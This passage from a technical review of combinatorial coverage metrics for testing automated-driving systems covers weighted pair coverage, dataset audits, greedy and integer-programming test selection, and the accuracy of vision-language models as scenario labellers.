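In the paper, the upper sum includes every image because the definition assumes that none violates a constraint, but simulated images can. In the short list of weather and lanes, a test set that fills all 15 feasible pair cells and also contains a simulated car in the second lane of a one-lane road would score 16/15, or 107%. Restricting both sums to feasible cells prevents this.

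Cheng and colleagues allow three ways of combining weights and use the product unless they state otherwise. Suppose "rainy" and "night" have the weights shown on the left. The cell (rainy, night) then requires this many images:

| Weights | Product | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The product makes the requirement grow fastest when several important conditions coincide. With the sum, a pair already needs two images when both weights are 1. As the bottom row shows, a weight of zero in the product removes every cell that contains the value. If "night" has a weight of zero, a test set without night images can reach 100% coverage, just as it could under a false constraint, but a reviewer who reads only the constraints won't notice the exclusion.

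The paper's example has three categories, each with the values 0, 1 and 2, and six images:

- three images of (2, 0, 2)
- two images of (1, 1, 1)
- one image of (0, 2, 0)

Let every weight be 2, so that for k = 1 each value requires two images. In the first category, value 2 has three images, but only two count. Value 1 has two images and value 0 has one, so the total is 5 out of a required 6. The other two categories also give 5 out of 6, so coverage is 15/18, or 83%.

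For k = 2, each cell requires 2 × 2 = 4 images. When the six images are projected onto the first two categories, three fall into cell (2, 0), two into (1, 1) and one into (0, 2). No cell has more than four images, so all six count. The nine cells for these two categories require 9 × 4 = 36 images. Over all three pairs of categories, coverage is 18/108, or 17%.

| k | All weights 1 | All weights 2, product |
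|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/9 = 100% | 15/18 = 83% |
| 2 | 9/27 = 33% | 18/108 = 17% |
| 3 | 3/27 = 11% | 6/216 = 3% |

The same six images can therefore score from 3% to 100%. With the maximum instead of the product, pair coverage would be 15/54, or 28%.

In another example, all weights are 1 except for value 2 in the first and third categories, which has a weight of 3. For whole scenarios, the required total is 75 images, and five of the six images count toward it. The preprint gives the result as 1/13, but its definition gives 5/75 = 1/15. Like the preprint's count of triple cells, this seems to be an arithmetic error that does not affect the method.

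Weights are awkward for a tester who cares about one particular combination, because they apply to values rather than cells. In the jaywalking example, the list of light, road user and place has 21 pair cells. A tester who wants 50 images of pedestrians at night could give pedestrians a weight of 10 and night a weight of 5. But those weights also require, for example, ten images of pedestrians by day and five of vehicles at night, and the required total rises from 21 to 122. Setting the one cell to 50 directly would raise the total only to 70. The formula allows this, although the paper's definition doesn't provide for it.

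The paper describes weights as the relative importance of conditions but gives no method for choosing them. Requiring a certain number of images also doesn't ensure that they differ from each other, since nine consecutive frames from one video would satisfy a requirement of nine.

### Audits of two public datasets

Gladisch and colleagues measured the pair coverage of two public collections of driving images. Neither collection had detailed records of the driving conditions, so the group instead used segmentation labels, which assign each pixel to a class such as road, bus or traffic light. They treated each class as a yes-or-no category and counted it as present if it covered at least about 50 pixels.

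| Images | Number of images | Classes | Pair cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

The figures show which things appear together in an image, such as a bus with a traffic light. They do not measure weather or time of day, so a dataset recorded entirely at noon could score just as well. The audit also did not exclude any pair cells as impossible.

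Three labels account for 195 of the roughly 229 empty cells in the Cityscapes training set because they never vary. The recording vehicle itself and the area outside the region of interest are labelled in every image, and licence plates are labelled in none. Street scenes with cars contain licence plates, so that label is missing because of how people annotated the images. Without these three labels, the list would have 1,860 pair cells, and the training set would cover about 98% of them.

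Removing the three constant labels changes the comparison with A2D2, a larger dataset from Audi. Gladisch and colleagues link A2D2's higher score to its larger number of images, but without those labels the Cityscapes training set scores higher with less than a quarter as many images. A2D2 also has gaps, mainly in combinations with the classes for rain or dirt, speed bumps and the recording car. It lacks one of the four combinations in 101 of its 703 pairs of classes.

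The Cityscapes validation set has a more serious gap. It contains no tunnels, so developers cannot use it to find out how well a network works in one. The three constant labels also lower the set's score, which would be about 90% without them.

The group's test generator, PICT, calculated that full pair coverage would take four more images in the training set and five more in the validation set. A few well-chosen images can close all the gaps because each one covers 561 pairs of conditions. But the rarest pairs would then appear in only one image each, which is a good reason to require more than one image per pair.

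### An empty cell behind a high average

The missing tunnels lower the validation set's coverage by at most 2.8 percentage points. This follows from the way the formula counts. If there are n categories with v values each and no constraints, the share of cells of k categories that contain one particular value is

k / (n · v)

With twenty categories of three values each, any given value appears in 2/60, or 3.3%, of all pairs. If one of the values is "night", a test set with no night images can reach 96.7% pair coverage. With forty such categories, it could reach 98.3%. Adding categories that are easy to cover makes a serious gap look smaller.

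A single missing pair has even less effect. If the only empty cell is (pedestrian, night), coverage in the list of twenty categories is 1,709/1,710, or 99.9%. It would be the same if the only empty cell were (cloudy, straight road). Weights can increase the penalty for the more important cell, but the result is still an average.

The tester should therefore publish the empty cells along with the percentage. In their example with six categories, Cheng and colleagues print a table for every pair of categories, naming an image that fills each cell and marking the one impossible cell with an X. Such tables work for 70 cells, but for 1,710 it is more useful to list the empty and underfilled cells with the reason for each gap: nobody has collected the image yet, the simulator cannot produce it, or the team considers the combination unimportant. Testers can also set a minimum for each critical cell,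 so that surplus images elsewhere cannot make up for a shortage there.

Multiplying other results by the coverage figure doesn't solve the problem. In their paper on dependability metrics, Cheng and colleagues suggest using scenario coverage to scale down measures such as accuracy. A network with 95% accuracy and 90% coverage would then get 85.5%, which is not its accuracy under any set of conditions. If the uncovered tenth of the cells includes the hardest ones, the network could do much worse there.

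### TNO's measures for recorded traffic

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, apply a similar count to recorded driving. They work at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. In their paper, a scenario is a traffic situation that unfolds over time, and each belongs to a type such as "cut-in in front of the ego vehicle". The ego vehicle is the one from whose position they describe the scene. Tags add details, for example that another vehicle is alongside on the left.

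A cell in their measure combines one tag with one type of situation. If N is the number of recorded situations in a cell and n is the required number, then

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of types)

This is the weighted pair formula with the same requirement for every pair, restricted to pairs of a tag and a type. It doesn't count pairs of tags, so a database with cut-ins in rain and cut-ins at night can reach full coverage without a cut-in on a rainy night.

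The group tested the measure on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted over 200,000 situations. Pairing the 18 tags with the ten types gives 180 cells. Coverage is 100% if each cell needs ten situations. Based on the published counts, it is 96.6% if each cell needs 100 and 88.2% if each needs 1,000.

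At a requirement of 100 situations per cell, only nine cells fall short, but eight of them belong to the two types in which the ego vehicle changes lane. The average of 96.6% does not show this concentration. The emptiest cell has 12 situations, in which the ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind it in the adjacent lane while another nearby vehicle moves to the right. Other cells fill automatically, because every situation with a vehicle ahead in the same lane gets the tag "same lane in front". The 18 tags describe only the surrounding vehicles, so even 100% coverage would leave weather and light unmeasured.

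The formula has no constraints, so it divides by all combinations of tags and types. De Gelder and colleagues point out that some combinations rarely occur, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, and that full coverage may be neither possible nor necessary. They do not say what coverage would be sufficient.

Their other measures help detect omissions from the list itself, which k-projection coverage cannot do. One is the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one type of situation, which was about 75% in highD. In the remaining quarter, no surrounding vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions, and adding a type for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. A type as broad as "driving on a motorway" would also raise it to 100%, so the measure works only if the types are specific.

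Another measure is the share of nearby vehicles that are main participants in at least one situation. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, this share was 100% within 10 metres but lower at greater distances. Vehicles two lanes away were never main participants, because none of the ten situation types gave them a role. Testers of perception networks could similarly look for labelled objects in their recordings that fit no value in the category list.

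### WM-Cov and generated drives

Some simulators now use generative networks called world models, which produce the next moments of a drive in response to the vehicle's own actions. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a coverage measure for tests of driving planners in such simulators. They sort each simulated drive by six aspects, including the driving conditions, the type of interaction and the kind of failure. Their coverage score mixes single aspects with pairs:

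score = α × (weighted average coverage of single aspects) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. The weights here set how much each aspect contributes to the average, not how many drives it requires. Only selected pairs count, such as interaction with risk level.

A mixed score is harder to interpret than two separate ones. The six images in the earlier example cover 100% of single values and 33% of pairs, so with α = 0.5 they would score 67%. A test set that covers 67% of both would get the same score. Reporting both figures would take no more work and would show how many pairs are missing.

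WM-Cov's more useful contribution is distinguishing the conditions a tester requested, those that occurred in the simulation, and those supported by valid, non-duplicate drives. A tester may request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars. Cheng and colleagues' image-generation method assumes that the generator always produces the requested scenario. Without that assumption, testers have to measure coverage from labels on the finished images.

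Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to the DriveArena simulator, using two driving planners, two durations and six descriptions of conditions. Of these, 304 produced complete drives and 56 produced partial ones. One planner gave no response in any of its 15 longer drives in cloudy weather, but a count of requests would still have included them as tests. The group did not independently check how closely the generated images followed the reference images, so a complete drive does not prove that the requested fog or rain was visible.

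They also compared ways of selecting 100 of 1,219 events that a traffic simulator had produced. More than half of the events were artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the digital map.

| Selection method | Coverage score | Valid failures of the driving system | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
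| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone gave the highest coverage score, but 58 of the 100 events were useless as evidence. WM-Cov's coverage was 1.4 percentage points lower, but it selected no such events. This advantage is partly built in, because WM-Cov's selection rule penalises the same artefacts that the comparison counts. In a check of 141 events, the labels correctly separated artefacts from other events every time but matched exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disagreements about which failures were duplicates.

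## Choosing the next scenarios to test

A tester with a list of empty cells still has to decide which images to make. One image per empty cell is usually far more than necessary, because each image fills many cells. The Bosch table has ten categories, so each image fills 45 pair cells. The group's existing tests left 146 of the 321 pairs empty. Dividing 146 by 45 suggests that four new images might be enough, but the group's tool proposed 15.

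Cheng and colleagues formally define the task as finding the smallest set of scenarios such that adding one image of each to the existing images brings k-projection coverage to 100%. The result is a list of scenario descriptions, such as (rainy, two lanes, first lane), and someone still has to record or simulate the images. If there are no images yet, the task is to find the smallest covering array.

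### Covering single values

For k = 1 without constraints, a simple procedure finds the smallest set of new scenarios. To build each scenario, the program picks a value in each category that has fewer images than required. If a category has no such value, the program leaves it open and fills in any value at the end. The program then updates its counts and repeats this until every value has enough images.

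In the weighted example, each value required two images, and the six images gave a coverage of 15/18. They were one image short for value 0 in the first category, value 2 in the second and value 0 in the third. The procedure combines these values into the scenario (0, 2, 0), and one image of that scenario raises coverage to 100%.

No method can need fewer scenarios than this procedure. A category's shortage is the total number of images missing across its values. A new image shows only one value of each category, so it can reduce the largest shortage by at most one, and the procedure does so in every round. If there are no images at the start, the Bosch table therefore needs five scenarios, one for each street condition.

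The procedure assumes that any values can be combined. Suppose all existing images show the first lane of a two-lane road. The values "one lane" and "second lane" are missing, and the procedure would put both into one scenario. A one-lane road has no second lane, so the tester needs two scenarios to cover both values.

### Why pairs and triples are harder

With pairs, the value chosen in one category affects which values are useful in all the others. The problem stays easy in the special case where every category is yes-or-no, there are no constraints and there are no existing images. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction for this case, in which the tests are the rows of a table and the categories are its columns. An even number of tests covers all pairs as long as every column is half yes and half no, and no two columns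 are identical or exact opposites. If two columns never showed the pair (yes, no), every yes in the first would have a yes beside it in the second. Since both columns have the same number of yeses, they would be identical. Similar reasoning applies to the other three pairs.

Six tests can cover all 180 pair cells (combinations of values for two categories) of ten yes-or-no categories, which span 1,024 scenarios. Each category gets a column listing its value in each test, with three yeses and three noes. There are 20 such columns, or ten after removing one from each pair of opposites. Any two of those ten columns contain all four yes-or-no combinations.

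Forbidding some of the pairs makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases.

For triples, Cheng and colleagues prove that finding just the single best next scenario is NP-hard, even without constraints, by translating 3-SAT into a coverage problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three parts each, such as (A or not B or C), and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

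In the translation, every variable becomes a category with the values 0 (false), 1 (true) and 2 (filler). Cells that contain a 2 have a weight of zero, so they do not count. For each clause, the data set has one image with the only combination of values that makes the clause false. All the other categories in that image are set to 2, so it fills exactly one cell that counts. For example, the image for (A or not B or C) has A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0.

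The coverage question is then whether one new scenario can fill a new cell for every set of three categories. Such a scenario must avoid the value 2 and all the filled cells. The filled cells are the combinations that make some clause false, so a scenario that avoids them makes every clause true. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula gives such a scenario.

For example, four variables give four selections of three categories and 32 cells that count. The clauses (A or not B or C) and (B or C or not D) fill two of them. The scenario A = 0, B = 0, C = 1, D = 0 makes both clauses true and fills four more cells, which raises coverage from 2/32 to 6/32. A program that could quickly find the best next scenario for any data set would therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

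This applies to the worst case, where the images encode a logical formula. A tester with twenty ordinary categories may not have to wait long for an answer.

### Finding the best next scenario with an integer program

Cheng and colleagues use 0-1 integer programming, in which a solver chooses 0 or 1 for each variable to maximise a sum subject to linear inequalities. Their program has two kinds of variables:

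- For every value of every category, a variable x is 1 if the new scenario has that value.
- For every cell with too few images, a variable y is 1 if the new scenario belongs to that cell.

A scenario has exactly one value per category, so for the weather

x(sunny) + x(cloudy) + x(rainy) = 1

An inequality links each cell to the values that define it. For the pair (rainy, two lanes) it is

0 ≤ x(rainy) + x(two lanes) − 2 · y(rainy, two lanes) ≤ 1

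If the scenario is rainy and has two lanes, the two x variables add up to 2. With y = 0, the middle expression would be 2, which exceeds the upper limit of 1, so y must be 1. If the scenario lacks at least one of these values, the x variables add up to 1 or 0. With y = 1, the middle expression would be negative, so y must be 0. For cells of k categories, the sum has k variables, the factor 2 becomes k, and the upper limit becomes k − 1.

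The solver maximises the sum of the y variables, which is the number of underfilled cells that gain an image from the new scenario. All these cells count equally, although the paper suggests favouring those with higher weights when full coverage is not achievable.

Constraints enter as further inequalities. The lane rule forbids one combination, so at most one of its two values can be present:

x(one lane) + x(second lane) ≤ 1

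Each clause of a rule becomes a requirement that at least one of its parts is true. The published program stops when no cell needs more images. If the constraints make some cells impossible to fill, that never happens, so the program must also stop when the best possible sum is zero. A best possible sum of zero means that no allowed scenario fills any of the remaining cells, so the run that generates the tests also checks feasibility.

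For twenty categories of three values each, the program has 60 x variables and at most 1,710 y variables for pairs or 30,780 for triples. As the cells fill up, their y variables disappear and the program gets smaller.

### Why the best next scenario can lead to a larger set

The program uses a greedy method, which means it finds one scenario at a time and takes the largest immediate gain without considering later steps. The set it builds can be larger than necessary even if every choice is the best available.

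Three yes-or-no categories are enough to show this. Suppose they are rain, night and pedestrian, with 12 pair cells.

| Test | Smallest set | A possible greedy set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none of the three | none of the three |
| 2 | rain and night | rain, night and pedestrian |
| 3 | rain and pedestrian | rain only |
| 4 | night and pedestrian | night only |
| 5 | | pedestrian only |

The second greedy test fills three new cells, the most any test can fill at that point. It leaves six cells empty, and each further test can fill at most two of them, so the greedy set needs five tests. Choosing "rain and night" second would also fill three new cells but lead to a set of four tests. The program ranks the two tests equally because it only counts the new cells each one fills.

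*Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) also notes that, in software testing, choosing the best next test is NP-hard, and that even doing so at every step does not guarantee the smallest set of tests. Exact methods have succeeded in very few cases. Slower search methods such as simulated annealing have found many of the smallest known sets, but they need too much time and memory for many problems of practical size, which leaves greedy methods for those problems.

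If there are no constraints, greedy selection guarantees a limit on the number of tests needed. With three values per category, a random scenario has a one-in-nine chance of belonging to any given pair cell, so on average it fills a ninth of the empty cells. The greedy choice fills at least as many as the average. Each test therefore reduces the number of empty cells by at least a ninth, and for twenty categories, 64 tests are enough to fill all 1,710 cells. For forty categories, which have 7,020 cells, the limit is 76, only 12 tests more, although the number of possible scenarios is squared.

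Cheng and colleagues mention that a program that returns several scenarios at once might be an improvement. Choosing one at a time helps testers who may run out of time or money, because the early tests fill the most cells. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) distinguishes between methods that reorder a finished set of tests for this purpose and methods that consider the order while generating the set.

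### The six-category prototype

Cheng and colleagues tried the integer program on a camera system that detects cars in front of the vehicle. They used six categories. Weather has three values, and the other five have two each: straight or curvy lane, number of lanes, current lane, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car. These categories give 96 scenarios and 70 pair cells. The lane rule reduces the scenarios to 72 and the cells to 69.

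The experiment started with five images captured at random in a simulator. The program then proposed new scenarios until all the pairs were covered, which took six more simulated images. According to the paper's coverage tables, the last of these filled only one new cell, (sunny, curvy), because the other ten images had already covered the other 68.

A complete set needs at least seven images because the weather and lane categories alone require seven. The following set, worked out by hand for this list, shows that seven are enough.

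| Weather | Lanes | Current lane | Road | Car ahead | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | one | first | straight | no | yes |
| Sunny | two | second | curvy | yes | no |
| Cloudy | one | first | straight | yes | no |
| Cloudy | two | second | curvy | no | yes |
| Cloudy | two | first | any | any | any |
| Rainy | one | first | curvy | no | no |
| Rainy | two | second | straight | yes | yes |

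Starting with the five existing images instead of none thus reduced the number of new images by only one. Images collected without a plan tend to repeat the same combinations, and the program can only choose new images to cover the combinations they miss. The paper does not claim that six was the fewest that could have been added.

### Covering sets for the Bosch intersection

Gladisch and colleagues used PICT, an open-source test generator from Microsoft. PICT also builds one test at a time, but it uses a fast heuristic instead of an exact solver. It marks every cell as covered, uncovered or excluded by a constraint, and stops when none are uncovered. The table lists its results for the pedestrian at the intersection, with the reflection rule applied. The lower limit in the last column is the number of combinations of the k largest categories that the reflection rule leaves free, because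 each combination needs its own test.

| k | Cells | Tests from PICT | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 | 60 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 | 180 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 | 360 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 | 720 |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 | 1,440 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 | 2,880 |

Covering every pair takes at least 20 tests, because each of the five street conditions must be tested at each of the four times of day. PICT found a set of 21. The paper calls 21 a lower bound, but PICT's result does not rule out a set of 20. At k = 8, PICT generated a set in only 11 seconds, but that set includes almost half of the 9,216 feasible scenarios, so a team that has to stage or render every test will probably stop at pairs or triples.

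PICT's sets are sometimes further from the minimum than this. It produced 13 tests for the 34 yes-or-no classes of Cityscapes, although the half-and-half construction covers up to 35 such classes with eight.

The 20 combinations of street condition and time of day also explain why PICT had to add 15 tests to Bosch's existing eight. Each new test shows only one street condition at one time of day, so each missing combination of the two required another test, however many other pairs the old tests had covered. A tester can estimate how many more tests are needed by counting the missing combinations in the largest pair of categories instead of looking at the overall percentage.

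Splitting a large category can also make the test set smaller. Suppose a category has the values light rain, heavy rain, light snow and heavy snow. Combining it with four times of day takes at least 16 tests. If the tester separates the type of precipitation from its intensity, the lower limit drops to eight, but the set may no longer include heavy snow at night, because that is now a combination of three values rather than two. How testers split the factors therefore determines which combinations the set is guaranteed to include, a point *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes about tests for models that answer questions about images.

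### Comparison with random scenarios

To imitate unplanned driving, Gladisch and colleagues drew random sets of scenarios from the same table, 100 sets of each size. Sets of 21 scenarios missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about 3.2. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two.

These averages agree with a simple calculation. Each combination of street condition and time of day has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a random scenario. The chance that 50 scenarios all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so on average 1.5 of the 20 combinations are missing. That is nearly half of the 3.2 missing pairs. Each pair of yes-or-no values has a 1 in 4 chance of appearing in a scenario, so these pairs are almost never missing.

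Random selection does quite well, covering 99% of the pairs with 50 tests. But the experiment made every value equally likely, which is not true on real roads. In most places, far fewer than one image in 20 would show an icy street in the evening, so a recording campaign without a plan would leave more gaps than the random sets did. With the planned set, the tester also knows in advance that 21 tests suffice, whereas with random tests someone has to keep measuring coverage.

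### Adding a category later

Category lists usually change, so the tests should remain usable when they do. The Bosch group's combined model of roads and lanes has 15 categories and 6,604 pair cells, for which PICT generated 420 tests. Adding road friction created another 484 cells, but PICT still generated 420 tests when it started from scratch, because it could include the friction values in tests that were necessary anyway.

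Keeping the old tests required more testing. Since they all counted as "normal" friction, each of the three other friction values still had to appear with every value of every other category. PICT covered these pairs with 63 additional tests. Each test has only one friction value and one value from each other category, so covering the pairs takes at least three times as many tests as the largest category has values. Sixty-three tests could be enough only because no category in the model has more than 21 values.

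Gladisch and colleagues then assigned random friction values to the 420 old tests. In nine of ten attempts, the existing tests covered every pair, and in the tenth, they missed one. This suggests an easy precaution for testers who use simulated images. They can vary every setting the simulator offers, including those not on the category list, and store the values. If one of these settings later becomes a category, many of its cells will already be full. With recorded images, this works only if the conditions varied enough and the tester can still determine them.

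### Boundary values and search

A covering set gives only a range for each condition, so the tester still has to pick a value within it. "Moderate rain", for example, can mean anything from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a common sequence in which a greedy algorithm generates the covering set, random sampling picks values from each range, often according to their real-world frequency, and clustering reduces them to a few representative hazardous cases. Sampling by frequency mostly produces typical values, so the tests may never include the heaviest rain in a range.

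*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) proposes testing the edges of every numerical range first. The method then adds a covering set of pairs or triples for the most influential categories, followed by tests for each known malfunction. Finally, it samples further tests, with more in frequent conditions, until the results in each cell are precise enough. This last step can account for most of the tests, because the paper's formula requires 185 tests to estimate the success rate in a single cell to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

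Testing boundary values need not add many tests to the covering set. If "moderate rain" appears in two of the tests, the tester can use its lower limit, 2.5 mm/h, in one and its upper limit, 7.6 mm/h, in the other.

The edges of the ranges are the tester's choice, though, and a system may fail somewhere else. The case study by Arab and colleagues shows this well. They simulated a car approaching a truck that blocks a junction. Braking alone avoids the crash if the time to collision is at least

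v / (2μg)

where v is the car's speed, μ the road friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. On a dry road with μ = 1, the limit is 0.42 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.02 seconds at 72 km/h. In one comparison, the group divided time to collision at 0.7 and 1.3 seconds. A test at exactly 0.7 seconds is on the borderline only at about 49 km/h. At other speeds, it is clearly easy or clearly hopeless for a car that can only brake.

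For this study, the group ran a dense grid of 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision, plus other runs with varying friction, instead of building its proposed minimum set. The borderline estimated from a coarse grid of 25 runs had been off by up to half a second. In the simulation, the group also assumed that perception works, so the result concerns braking and steering. But a detector's limits can depend on several quantities in the same way, such as rain and distance.

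A search can look for such borderlines by using the result of one test to choose the next. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) combined such a search with a covering set to test the planning and control software of Apollo 6, Baidu's driving system. The simulator supplied the positions of surrounding objects in place of a perception network. The tool first used the integer program to generate 15 scenarios that covered as many pairs as possible, with rules such as "no roundabouts" because the simulated part of San Francisco had none. It then created three simulated drives for each scenario.

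If a drive went well, the tool added another vehicle on course to meet the tested car at a chosen point. If this vehicle reached the point much too early, the tool moved its starting position further away, and if it arrived too late, the tool moved it closer. The number of vehicles had to stay within the original scenario's range, which kept the search for failures within the cells selected by the covering set. For example, "mild traffic" allowed three to six vehicles, so a drive with four could get two more.

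| Drives | Total | With any problem | With a collision or near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the covering set | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| After adding vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 |

The share of drives with a collision or near-collision rose from 11% to 48%. Some increase was likely because the search aimed the added vehicles at the car. The 48% should not be read as an estimate of how often Apollo would crash in traffic. Many problems already appeared in the covering set. For example, the software sometimes failed to make a simple right turn because it had not changed lanes first. Li and colleagues used the tool to win a 2021 testing competition against more than 110 other teams.

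Many researchers concentrate on the search for critical scenarios. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests, selected 16 papers on testing systems that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. All 16 aim primarily to generate critical scenarios, and eight do so through constraints or search. A search that keeps returning to the same weakness can produce hundreds of failures from a few cells and leave the others empty. One way to avoid some of this, described in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), is to use combinatorial testing to supply the fixed parts of a scenario, such as the road layout, and a measure of danger to guide the choice of how the traffic moves.

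## Matching images to scenarios

Coverage figures are calculated from labels, so an image of a dry day labeled "rainy" still fills a rainy cell. The figures are therefore only as reliable as the matching between images and scenarios. Testers either start with recorded images and identify the scenario each one shows, or start with a list of untested scenarios and obtain an image of each.

### Metadata, masks and human annotators

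The easiest labels to obtain come from data stored with the recording. The time and GPS position determine where the sun was, and a map supplies the road type and number of lanes. But these data describe the location rather than the image, so they can show that the sun was low and straight ahead but not that a lorry was blocking the glare. Maps also go out of date at roadworks, and weather stations miss local showers.

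Segmentation masks, the pixel labels used in the audit of Cityscapes, show what is in the picture and how large it appears. They work well for categories such as "pedestrian present", but most sets of classes have none for dusk or drizzle.

Human annotators can label anything they can see, if they agree on what the words mean. In BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images, "snowy" includes scenes with snow on the ground. *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (Rivera, Lübberstedt et al., 2025) uses the word only for falling snow. A sunny morning after a snowfall is therefore "snowy" under the first definition and "clear" under the second, so a tester who merges the two sources gets two different kinds of image in the same cell.

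A definition can also make a cell impossible to fill. The labelling instructions for *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving situations, classify a scene as rainy if rain is falling, the road is wet and reflecting, the road has puddles, or the wipers are running. No image can therefore be labelled as showing a wet, reflecting road in clear weather, although drivers see such roads after rain.

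### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. To add a category, the tester writes another question, whereas a conventional classifier needs new labelled images and more training.

Rivera and colleagues measured how often such answers are right. They selected 257 twenty-second scenes from drives in Germany over six months and labelled the middle frame of each by hand in 16 categories. They asked GPT-4 and a range of open models the same questions. The table gives the best model's results for six of the categories. The second score, macro F1, combines missed and false labels for each value and averages over the values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

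| Category | Correct labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road condition | 99.2% | 86.6% |
| Person present | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Time of day | 90.7% | 54.1% |
| Weather | 76.7% | 37.5% |
| One-way or two-way street | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| Number of lanes | 49.4% | 28.6% |

For weather, the gap between the two scores matters a lot. The model classified about three quarters of the scenes correctly but did badly on the rarer values, which are usually the ones a coverage tester is looking for. In one rainy scene, most models answered "snowy" based on the visible snow, without taking into account the water drops on the lens. The table also somewhat overstates performance, because the best model for each category was chosen after the results were known.

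An image lands in the right pair cell only if both of its labels are correct. If errors in weather and number of lanes were independent, only 0.767 × 0.494, or about 38%, of the images would end up in the right cell for these two categories. It makes sense here to take the number of lanes from a map, the time of day from the clock and the weather from the image.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested a much finer list of 232 driving conditions, such as types of road marking or weather. They collected ten images for each condition and asked four models to identify what the images showed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the intended condition in 73% of the images. For the weather conditions, the models ranged from 32% to 77%. The wording of the questions made a big difference. GPT-4o found 40% of the conditions when it received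 them as one long list, and 73% with definitions, step-by-step instructions and a separate prompt for each of five groups. Asking it to check its own answers reduced the share to 36%.

Those percentages measure recall, the share of the conditions present in an image that the model finds. Precision matters more for coverage, because a condition reported by mistake still fills a cell. The test could not measure precision because each image had only one label, even if it showed several conditions. In a second test on street images with complete annotations, the same Gemini model found 97.7% of the objects and road features in question, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found fewer, and 18% of its reports were wrong.

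Models also tend to err toward particular labels. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) describes a small model that labelled every snowy highway scene and more than 90% of the clear ones correctly, but classified some rainy scenes as clear when the rain was hard to see. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, but someone will still have to decide whether snow on the ground counts as snowy weather.

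### What wrong labels do to the coverage figure

The six-category example from Cheng and colleagues has 69 feasible pair cells. Suppose that each cell rests on a single image of its own and that 5% of these images belong in a different cell. Then

69 × 0.05 = 3.45

so three or four cells count as filled although they are empty. The report gives 100% coverage, and the true figure is about 95%. The chance that all 69 cells are right is 0.95⁶⁹, or about 3%.

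This calculation treats the cell as one label. If the two labels behind a pair are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, the share of wrong cells rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, or almost seven cells. In a compact test set, the errors also come in groups. In this example, each image fills 15 pair cells, and a wrong weather label affects five of them.

Requiring two images per cell would prevent most false fills if the model's errors were independent. With a 5% error rate per image, both images would be wrong in only 0.25% of cells, so on average 0.17 of the 69 cells would be falsely filled. But the errors are not independent, because a model that mistakes old snow for snowfall in one image will do so again in the next.

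A related problem arises in large collections, where even a low error rate can produce many wrong labels. Suppose that 10,000 recorded images include no fog and that a model wrongly reports fog in 5% of them. The tester then has about 500 "foggy" images, spread over day and night and every type of road, so the fog cells look well covered. Raising the minimum number of images hardly helps, but having a person confirm the images that the coverage claim depends on does. If one image per cell is enough, the person has to check at most 69 images here, or 321 for the Bosch intersection, plus the next candidate each time a label turns out to be wrong.

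### Searching recordings and staging scenes

To fill an empty cell with a real image, the tester can first search existing recordings with the same models. Their errors matter less here because a person can reject a false hit in a few seconds, and a missed image does no harm if the recordings contain another one. Ünal and colleagues similarly consider their models' 73% too low for a vehicle to rely on while driving, but useful for offline work that people supervise.

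Narrowing the search by time and place first is much faster than running a model on every image. Rivera and colleagues measured up to 0.42 seconds per question and image for one of the faster models on a single graphics processor, and up to 15 seconds for one of the most accurate. At these rates, searching a million images, which a camera taking ten per second records in 28 hours, for all 16 categories would take 78 days with the first model and more than seven years with the second.

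Sometimes no images exist for a scenario. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that real test sets for bad weather are still relatively small and gives the example of Foggy Driving, which has 101 images. When 101 images are split by even a few road types, lighting conditions and road users, many combinations have one image or none.

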